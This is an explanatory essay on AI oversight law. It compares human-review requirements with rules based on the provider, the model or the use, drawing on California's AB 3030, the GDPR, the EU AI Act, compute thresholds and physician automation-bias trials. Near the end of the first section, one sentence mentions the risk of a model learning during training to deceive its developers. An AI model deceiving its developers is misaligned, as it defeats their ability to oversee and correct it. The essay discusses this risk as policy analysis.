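# Should AI oversight rules depend on the review process or on who provides the model?

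## What an AI oversight rule can depend on

AI oversight rules are legal requirements on the organisations that develop, sell or use artificial intelligence. Most are recent. The European Union's data protection regulation, which took effect in 2018, gave people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions on matters such as credit and benefits. The EU passed a dedicated AI Act in 2024. In the United States, state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills by mid-2025, according to *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026).

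Some AI oversight rules are review requirements, under which a human must check an AI output before it takes effect, whichever system produced it. Others are provider restrictions, which license, limit or ban AI according to the company that supplies it. Model restrictions are similar to provider restrictions, but they apply to a named model or to any model with a stated technical property, such as the amount of computation used to train it.

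The choice mattered less for the AI of ten years ago. Developers built most systems for one narrow job, such as telling a malignant tumour from a benign one or predicting who would repay a loan, and as Hadfield points out, an identifiable business was behind each use. A rule about the tool and a rule about the job would have covered much the same cases. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. The same model can draft a hospital letter and computer code within the same minute, for customers its developer has never met, so the two rules now cover different cases.

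### The parts of a rule

A hospital might use a language model to draft letters to patients about their test results and treatment. The company that developed the model, or that sells the letter-writing product under its own name, is a provider. The hospital is the deployer, because it uses the system in its work. The EU AI Act distinguishes the two roles in much the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*). Under its definition, a hospital that commissions its own letter-writing system and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider.

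California's AB 3030, a statute reproduced in the AI legislation archive AGORA, covers almost exactly this case. It applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages to patients about clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified human clinician has read and reviewed the message, according to the subdivision reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75*. The statute doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024).

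That short law has all four parts of a rule. Its trigger, the fact that brings someone under it, is the use of generative AI for a clinical message. Its duty is to include the disclaimer and the instructions. Its addressee is the hospital, clinic or practice. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter on safety rules for dangerous industries, calls the addressee the "regulated entity", meaning the party that must comply and that bears the consequences if it does not. The exemption applies when a clinician reviews the message.

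AB 3030 does not require review. A hospital can send every letter unread if it prints the disclaimer and the contact details. The Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill, summarised it as a disclaimer law with an exemption for reviewed messages. If the law made review a duty instead of a ground for exemption, the hospital would have to pay someone to read every letter.

The trigger for a rule deserves the same care. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, separate what brings a developer under a statute from what the statute then requires, though they would like both to focus on large AI companies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) similarly calls for legal definitions that make clear what the law regulates, who is responsible, and which changes to a system create new obligations.

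### Five conditions and one letter

A legislator who wants to make the hospital's letters safer can base the rule on the review process, the provider, the model, an evaluated property of the model, or how the model is used.

An oversight rule can depend on the review process. For example, it could require a clinician to compare each AI-drafted letter with the patient's record and approve it before it leaves the hospital. All the obligations fall on the hospital, and the model's developer doesn't need to know the rule exists. The obligations stay the same when the hospital switches models, which is a large part of the appeal when new models arrive every few months. The law still has to define what counts as a review.

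**The provider.** A rule can require the hospital to buy letter-writing software only from licensed companies, or forbid it from buying from companies on a banned list. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) defines a licence as an authorisation that a business must obtain and keep in order to offer goods or services. Under this kind of rule, the provider does most of the work of complying, and the hospital only has to check a list. Of two identical drafts, one can be legal and the other illegal because they came from different companies' software.

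Registration is a milder requirement than a licence. Hadfield proposes that developers disclose to the government how they built and tested their most advanced models, with no standard to meet. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to verify the registration, as employers do if they fail to check a worker's right to work. But the government could also suspend a registration and so halt the use of a model, which makes her proposal closer to a licence than it first appears.

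A rule can depend on **the model**, applying either to a particular version or to every model above some amount of training computation. "Model" here means, as in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, the trained parameters and their architecture, without the software around them. The hospital cannot measure how much computation went into training, so the duty has to fall mainly on the developer. If the software supplier switches to a smaller model without announcing it, the rule may stop covering the letters even though their quality hasn't changed. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that rules tied to specific technologies give companies a reason to design systems that fall outside them.

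A rule can depend on **an evaluated property** of the model, which is something found by testing what the model can do, how often it fails or how it behaves. Such a rule might allow a model to draft letters only if it misstates a dose in fewer than one in 10,000 test cases. The statute must say whether the provider, the hospital or an independent laboratory runs the test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advises on where such rules should set their thresholds, gives a parallel from consumer law. US rules limit lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and laboratories test whether a toy complies.

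Test results seem a better basis for regulation than training computation because they describe what a model does, rather than how its developer made it. But a developer can estimate computation before training starts, whereas test results exist only once there is a model to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes that a duty is hard to impose if it should have begun before anyone knew that the rule applied. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if discovering a dangerous property brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it.

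A rule can depend on the model's **use**. In this case, the rule applies to the letter because it concerns a patient's health, but not to a canteen menu written by the same model. The EU AI Act largely works this way. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) describes how it sorts systems into four risk tiers by intended use and potential harm. Such a rule would naturally bind the hospital, although a legislator can also bind a provider that sells a product for that use.

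These rules are hard to write because they must define which uses they cover. AB 3030 covers only clinical information. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have covered any AI decision with a "material impact" on a person's access to services or opportunities such as banking, health care and employment. Ball and Ramakrishnan read its definition of a decision as broad enough to cover a small business that advertises a job on social media. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) suggest a rough starting test of whether a human who did the same task would warrant some kind of risk regulation. A human who wrote a letter about a patient's treatment plainly would.

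### Means, results and management

Regulators of factories and food plants faced a version of this choice long before AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of an organisation's work at which they apply. A rule on means applies while the organisation acts, and prescribes a technology or a step, such as fitting a particular type of valve. A rule on results sets a standard that the output must meet, such as a ceiling on emissions, and lets the organisation choose the method. A rule on management applies at the planning stage, and requires the organisation to study its own risks and write its own procedures.

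Food safety is their clearest case of management regulation. Since inspectors cannot see or smell most microbes, US regulators in the 1990s began requiring meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at every stage of production, find the points where they could control each one, set a limit for each point, and record what happened when a limit was not met. Processors did not need advance approval for their plans, but an inadequate plan could still put them in violation later.

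Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best type of rule depends on the industry. The government can regulate results if it can measure the harmful output cheaply. It can prescribe means if firms are similar and their technology changes little, because one good method will suit nearly all of them. The case for management rules is strongest when neither condition is met.

A review requirement is a rule on means. It requires a person to read the letter, and a hospital that does this has complied even if the letter goes out with errors. A rule on results would be expensive to enforce, since somebody would have to recheck a large sample of letters against the records. Constant changes in the technology normally count against a rule on means, but reading a letter is much the same task whichever model drafted it, so a review requirement may survive changes that would make a technical standard obsolete.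 This argument holds only if the reading catches errors, which is an empirical question.

Human oversight can also mean a duty to manage a system, which is easy to confuse with a duty to review its outputs because both go by the same name. Coglianese and Crum call for regulation that keeps humans holding the leash, by which they mean managers and engineers who audit a system, guide its training and monitor it throughout its life. A hospital could do all of that diligently without anyone reading a given letter before it goes out. Either kind of duty can be written more or less precisely. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from broad principles, which adapt well, to specific rules, which are easier to enforce.

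Licences are harder to classify, and the literature disagrees about them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* treats licensing as a form of prescriptive regulation. The National Academies put permits and licences among the strategies for securing compliance, alongside inspections and responses to complaints, and leave them out of the classification of rules. The second view is more useful here because the conditions for getting a licence can be of any type, so knowing that a law licenses AI providers reveals very little about what they must do. The provider of the letter-writing software might have to keep a log of every draft (means), stay under a maximum error rate (results) or run a risk-management programme (management). *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) likewise notes that licences may depend on risk mitigation or on performance standards.

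### How real rules combine them

Existing laws rarely rest on a single condition. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Federal Reserve more closely supervises US banks with at least $250 billion in assets, and its supervisors examine how those banks run their business. The US workplace safety rule for hazardous chemicals, another of Coglianese and Lazer's cases, applies based on the quantity of a listed substance on site. The company must then manage the risk through a hazard analysis, written operating procedures and a compliance audit every three years.

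AI statutes already combine different kinds of criteria. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it reserves its strictest rules for frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or more, so those rules depend on both the model and the provider. New York and Illinois have followed California's wording, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Act also bans some uses, such as social scoring by governments, and requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems.

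A legislator could do the same for the hospital. The rule could require a clinician to read every letter, allow reading only a sample if the model has passed an independent test, and let only licensed companies supply the software. Review would then be the duty, evaluation the basis for an exemption, and the provider's licence a condition of entry to the market. Legislators therefore rarely face a strict choice between regulating the review process and regulating the provider, because a single rule can do both, usually in different parts.

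The remaining choice is which condition of the combined rule to rely on for which harms. If that condition fails, patients are unprotected even if everyone satisfies the others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises governments to start from the purpose of a regulation when they decide where it should apply. In the hospital, the rule has several purposes, and they call for different conditions. A careful clinician can catch a wrong dose by reading the letter. But if a model describes treatment options slightly less fully to older patients, each letter may look fine on its own. The letters also won't show whether patient records have leaked from the supplier's servers. And some of the dangers that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan, such as a model learning during training to deceive its developers or a rival state stealing a developer's secrets, arise before any hospital has bought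 the model.

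## What counts as human review, and how well it catches errors

Suppose one of the hospital's AI-drafted letters tells a patient to take ten times the right dose. A review requirement protects that patient only if the clinician who checks the letter notices the mistake and can act on it. Lawmakers use "human review" and "human oversight" for arrangements as different as checking a letter carefully against the patient's record and clicking a button marked "approve". How often review catches errors depends heavily on the arrangement.

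### Four strengths of review

In its weakest form, human review only requires a person to be present, such as a hospital employee who presses "send" on each letter the software writes but can't edit it or hold it back. Review is stronger if that person can override the software, and stronger still if they understand enough to judge its output. A receptionist who can edit the letters can fix a misspelt name, but only a clinician with the patient's record open can see that a dose is wrong.

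Even a competent clinician may rarely disagree with the software if she has 300 letters to approve in a morning, or if her manager wants a written explanation for every draft she rejects. The strongest form of review therefore requires time, authority and a motive to disagree, as well as competence. If a statute says only that a human must review the letter, the hospital can choose the cheapest form of review.

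Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out more exactly what the strongest sense involves. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't provide it, and neither does an office where nobody acts on the reviewer's objections.
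- Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which takes sustained attention. Someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lack it, because the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander.
- Fitting intentions are present if the person actually wants to reduce the risk.

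Because all four are necessary, more of one can't make up for the lack of another. A screen that explains each draft more clearly would improve the clinician's epistemic access, but it wouldn't help much if she had stopped paying attention by the fiftieth letter.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. A reviewer who lacks one of them may therefore not be fully to blame for an error she misses, even though her name is on the letter. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this situation an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Overseers seem to notice when they are in this position. In a drone-crash experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less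 knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

### Approving every case or stepping in

The hospital could set up its software in two ways. The software could hold each letter in a queue until a clinician approves it, or it could send every letter at five o'clock unless a clinician stops it. The same clinician could sit at the same screen in both cases, but in the second the letters would go out even if she did nothing.

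In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) base their account of human involvement on the difference between a "gate", a human whose contribution is necessary for any output, and a "switch", a human who can prevent or change an output that would otherwise go ahead. The usual terms are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", but people use both so loosely that the distinction is often lost. On an older ten-level scale of automation, the computer acts if the human approves at level five, and gives the human a limited time to veto at level six. Baum and Laux argue that this seemingly small step towards automation changes the kind of role the human has.

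Under a review requirement, a person must review each output before it is used. Allowing staff to intervene is not a review requirement, because a hospital can allow it and still send every AI-drafted letter unread.

Baum and Laux argue that a person who is well prepared to intervene may provide better protection than one who must approve every case and does so without thinking, so a gate isn't necessarily safer. Their argument rests on definitions rather than data. They acknowledge the drawback that someone who only intervenes must stay alert to a process she isn't taking part in. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in the 1980s that automation can make the remaining human job harder in just this way. I expect the power to intervene would do very little to catch a wrong dose in a single letter, since nobody would have a reason to open that letter. It is better suited to failures that show up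 on a dashboard, such as a sudden jump in the number of letters that mention a particular drug.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person's explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law.

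The organisation must still protect the person's rights. If it relies on consent or a contract, it must at least give the person the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

Article 22 doesn't require human review, but human involvement takes a decision outside the article, much as a clinician's reading takes a letter outside California's disclaimer rule. This gives organisations a reason to add a human who does nothing. EU guidelines from 2018, quoted in the Spanish data protection authority's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, rule this out. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a machine's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice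 went further in the SCHUFA case and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

The AEPD also recommends asking whether the organisation punishes or discourages disagreement, whether the reviewer can step in before the decision takes effect, and whether she has enough time for each case. For example, someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each day would have to read about 21 pages a minute for eight hours.

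The UK has written a similar test into statute. Its version of the GDPR, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. However, a draft impact assessment by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), cites evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

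Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

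The article requires human review of outputs only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

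| The reviewer... | GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| is present | Yes, and a token presence doesn't count | Yes, but not for each output |
| can override | Must have authority to change the decision | Must be able to override, reverse or stop |
| understands enough to judge | Needs competence and all the relevant data | Must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
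| has time, authority and motive to disagree | Needs time for each case and freedom from pressure | Must be able to remain aware of automation bias; no mention of time |

Article 26 of the AI Act fills part of the gap in the last row by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the duty on automation bias falls mainly on providers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this focus doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. For example, the company that sells the hospital its software can put a warning about over-reliance on every screen, but the hospital decides how many letters each clinician gets.

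The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were running late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems were previously exempt.

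A separate Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, says the European Commission's proposal would have weakened Article 22, but an early compromise text among member states dropped that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they will next negotiate with the other EU institutions. Article 22 remains unchanged until those negotiations end.

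### Three hard cases

The hospital's software might show a clinician a list of 200 letters with a single button that approves them all. She is a gate under Baum and Laux's causal test, because no letter leaves without her click. Under the EU guidelines, she hasn't reviewed anything unless she has considered the relevant data for each letter. The guidelines' test is better, because the rule is meant to catch wrong doses and clicking a button doesn't catch them. If she has opened and checked all 200 letters, approving them together only saves her clicks.

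Checking a long batch item by item is also unpleasant. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four small groups of computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about focusing on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge. Faas and colleagues studied how participants experienced the work, not how many grading errors they found, but reviewers who find a task pointless are unlikely to keep doing it well.

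Another hospital might send all its letters automatically and have a clinician read one in 20 the following week. That is too late to count as review, because the patients already have the letters. According to the legal publisher Chambers, a human in the UK must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux likewise treat later checks as a way to correct the system's future behaviour. Reading the sample before the letters go out would count as review, but only of the letters in the sample.

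Later sampling can still find problems that reading each letter would miss. Gaube and colleagues recommend a separate review of aggregate results over days or weeks, for example to see whether a system treats groups of people differently. A clinician reviewing several hundred letters together might notice that the hospital's model describes treatment options less fully to older patients. A sensible law could require both kinds of check, but it shouldn't let a hospital count one as the other.

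The most difficult case is a second AI model that checks the first model's letters, after which a clinician signs whatever the second model has passed. It helps to ask, as Baum and Laux do, whether the human could have reached the same judgement independently. If the clinician sees only that the second model passed the letter, she adds no judgement of her own, and her signature shows only that the two models agreed. If she sees the letter, the record and the second model's objections, and sometimes overrules it, the second model is helping her to review. The two models may also make the same mistake, particularly if they were trained on similar text.

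Some designs leave the human out of the easy cases. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, it stands without review, and if there are several, a human chooses among them. On certain tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate. A strict review requirement would forbid this arrangement even where it reduces mistakes overall, because nobody checks the single-answer cases.

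### Doctors with wrong advice

Researchers can measure how well people check AI output by planting errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a test of this kind with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

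Half the physicians, chosen at random, received error-free advice. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group anyone was in, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

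These averages combine cases with planted errors and cases without them. If the second group did as well as the first on its three error-free cases, its first-choice diagnosis was right in roughly 62% of the cases with errors. At that rate, a hospital relying on such a check would stop many wrong letters but still send many out.

The result also bears on Article 14, which relies on overseers' awareness of automation bias. These physicians had more training in the weaknesses of AI than most clinicians are likely to get, and bad advice still lowered their scores. But the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

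In response to the trial, Zwaan and colleagues argued that any wrong information would have this effect. Their objection is fair, because no group in the trial received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The result therefore can't show that physicians trust a machine more than another source. The trial also had no group that worked without advice, so it can't show how much worse the flawed advice was than none.

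For a legislator, though, this objection matters less than it might seem. A wrong dose harms the patient whether the clinician missed it because she trusted the software too much or because she would have believed any source. The objection matters more for the choice of remedy. If people are bad at resisting wrong information from any source, warnings about AI will not help much, and better drafts or an independent source of facts may help more.

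A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one remedy. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI each assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The case ratings averaged the judgements of three other language models from different families.

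The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The two trials used different models and compared different things, so this gain does not mean the cues repaired about half of the earlier 14-point loss. The follow-up also tested its cues together, so it is unclear whether the benchmark figure or the traffic lights produced the gain.

One of the cues was a result from model evaluation, and the others were second opinions from other models. The reviewers did better when they knew more about how reliable the model was, both in general and in the case before them. This matters for the choice between regulating review and regulating models, because a law that requires review but gives reviewers no access to such information may leave them less able to catch errors.

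Errors were probably more common in both trials than in ordinary work, since half of the cases in the flawed groups contained one. In a hospital where one letter in 500 is wrong, a clinician will read hundreds of good drafts before she sees a bad one, and may have stopped looking for errors by then.

### Evidence from outside medicine

Reviewers can also fail to correct unfairness. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had the power to override the system but not always the fitting intentions.

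In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, cited by Baum and Laux, people who received algorithmic risk assessments made systematically different decisions, in some cases less accurate or less fair ones, even though they formally had the final say.

Legislators often want a human reviewer in order to catch discrimination, but a recruiter who shares the system's bias has no reason to object to its recommendations.

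### When the AI does better alone

Most of these experiments compare reviewers who received good advice with reviewers who received bad advice. Another comparison is between an AI system with a human checking it and the same system unchecked. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. Combining the two improved results where people were better than the AI on their own, but where the AI was better, adding a human made results significantly worse than using the AI alone.

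A reviewer has to tell the system's errors from its correct answers. If she is less accurate than the system, she will be wrong in many of the cases where she disagrees with it.

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The article reports on an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, in which Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue that as AI becomes consistently better than physicians at a task, asking a physician to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work, and perhaps a lot of it, by 2030.

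Their evidence that AI has overtaken physicians includes a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another comparison, which used 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, though the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

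Emanuel and colleagues suggest two causes for the poor performance of combined teams. Physicians may lose skill as they hand tasks over, as researchers have already seen among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. People also often override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and highly trained experts do this most. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, in which people trust software too much. The same clinician can make both mistakes at different times, so a rule that simply urges reviewers to be more sceptical could make things worse by leading them to spoil more correct drafts.

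There are good reasons not to abolish review on this evidence. The 2025 review found no gain from combining physicians with AI, which is a weaker result than the harm the essay predicts. The diagnostic comparisons put physicians against AI, so they provide little evidence about how well physicians check it. The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases and that a few recent studies still found physicians equal to or better than AI, for example on cases with unusual features. Two of the essay's four authors also have a financial interest in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

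Reviewers might also help in ways that average accuracy doesn't measure. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. They distinguish taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", where the human and the system together do better than either alone. A clinician who makes 20 letters slightly worse but stops one fatal overdose has lowered the letters' average quality, yet most patients would want her to keep reviewing them. Experiments that count every mistake equally can't show whether reviewers are good at catching the worst ones.

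### Green's critique and the replies

The most influential case against human oversight policies comes from Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms. According to a summary by Sterz and colleagues, he starts with a survey of 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which restrict fully automated decisions or require human discretion. He argues that the evidence gives little reason to think people can do what these policies require. People rely on faulty output in some situations and override accurate output in others, and attempts to help, such as training them or showing them the system's confidence, have had inconsistent results.

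Green argues that this makes the policies worse than useless, because a government that knows its system is unreliable can keep using it by pointing to the official who signs off each decision. Organisations often buy such systems to improve on human judgement, yet they then appoint the same people to correct them. Green would require evidence that people can oversee a particular system before anyone relies on their oversight.

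Sterz and colleagues reply that the record is mixed. In some studies, human operators identified a system's errors, and researchers have learned a good deal about what helps them do so. Poor results from reviewers who lacked time, information or authority don't show that reviewers who have them would fail too. The nudge trial supports this reply, since a fairly simple change to the screen improved physicians' scores.

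Another reply is that no single reviewer should be solely responsible for catching errors. Gaube and colleagues would add people who watch for patterns across many cases and people who check legal compliance, so that others might catch an error the first reviewer misses. Baum and Laux make a similar proposal for workplaces where the only plausible overseer is the person who runs the system. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is a reason not to assume that humans are better at judging unusual cases and taking ethical considerations into account, though some hope they are.

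These replies rebut the claim that human oversight can't work. They do much less to support a statute that simply requires it, because requiring a person to review decisions is far easier than ensuring that she is attentive, knowledgeable and willing to object. Green's demand for evidence therefore seems right, at least for decisions that can seriously hurt someone, and the replies are compatible with it. A hospital could meet that demand by slipping letters with known errors into its clinicians' queues and counting how many they caught.

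However, such a test would make a review requirement depend partly on the model, because the result would hold only for the clinicians and system tested. If the hospital switched to a new model whose mistakes were rarer and more plausible, it would have to run the test again.

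## How the law identifies a provider or a model

A hospital that retests its clinicians whenever it switches models has to know when the model has changed, and a regulator that licenses AI providers has to know which company to license. Neither is obvious when one company trains a model, another adapts it, a third runs it on its servers and a fourth sells the letter-writing software. Statutes settle these questions with definitions and numerical thresholds, which work better for simple products than for many of the products hospitals buy.

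The EU has the most detailed rules. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). Letter-writing software and the language model inside it can therefore have different providers with different duties.

### Becoming a provider

Under the definition the European Commission publishes, a company is the provider if it develops or commissions a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it.

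Another company can take over the role later. Under the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 25* page reproduces, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

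The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This obligation does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could include that restriction in its terms of service. A recruitment firm that used the chatbot to build a high-risk system anyway would then take on a provider's duties without any right to this help. These duties, like the rest of the high-risk regime, start in December 2027 at the earliest.

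Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A later change "substantially modifies" the system if the assessment didn't foresee the change and the change either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then starts using the software to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are probably substantial, which would make the retailer the software's provider under the Act.

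Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software on the past year's applications, or use the vendor's settings menu to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. Lowering the cut-off changes who gets an interview without changing any code. Schnurr points out that because the law compares each change with the original assessment, providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to write that assessment. The more changes a provider anticipates in it, the fewer will require a new one.

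A company can become a provider by changing an AI system's purpose. If it builds a CV-ranking tool on top of a general chatbot, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't modify the chatbot itself. The law is unclear on whether the purpose also changes when a company gives all its employees a general assistant and someone in HR uses it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees. If it does, many employers will become providers.

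### Thresholds for models

Legislators usually identify powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in operations such as additions and multiplications. Some thresholds are amounts of money instead.

| Threshold | What it decides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations, and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Whether the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose | Non-binding EU guideline |
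| 10²⁵ operations | Whether EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | In force |
| One third of the original model's training computation | Whether a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider | Non-binding EU guideline |
| 10²⁶ operations | Whether a model is a frontier model under California's SB 53 | In force |
| Annual revenue above $500 million | Whether a frontier developer faces SB 53's strictest rules | In force |
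| $1 billion a year spent on advanced AI research and development | Whether a company would be covered in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | Proposal |

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the 10²⁵ figure unchanged, as shown in the July 2026 text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The Commission must update the figure when necessary to keep up with the technology, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The figure was meant to identify the most advanced models, and it will do that badly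 if that many models exceed it.

For many large language models, a developer can estimate the number of operations used in training as 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 7.5 × 10²² operations, just under the threshold for a general-purpose model.

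The threshold is only a rough guide. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training used 10²⁴ operations. A provider that expects its model to pass 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly before training begins. The provider can contest the presumption that the model poses systemic risk, but not by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe enough to exclude.

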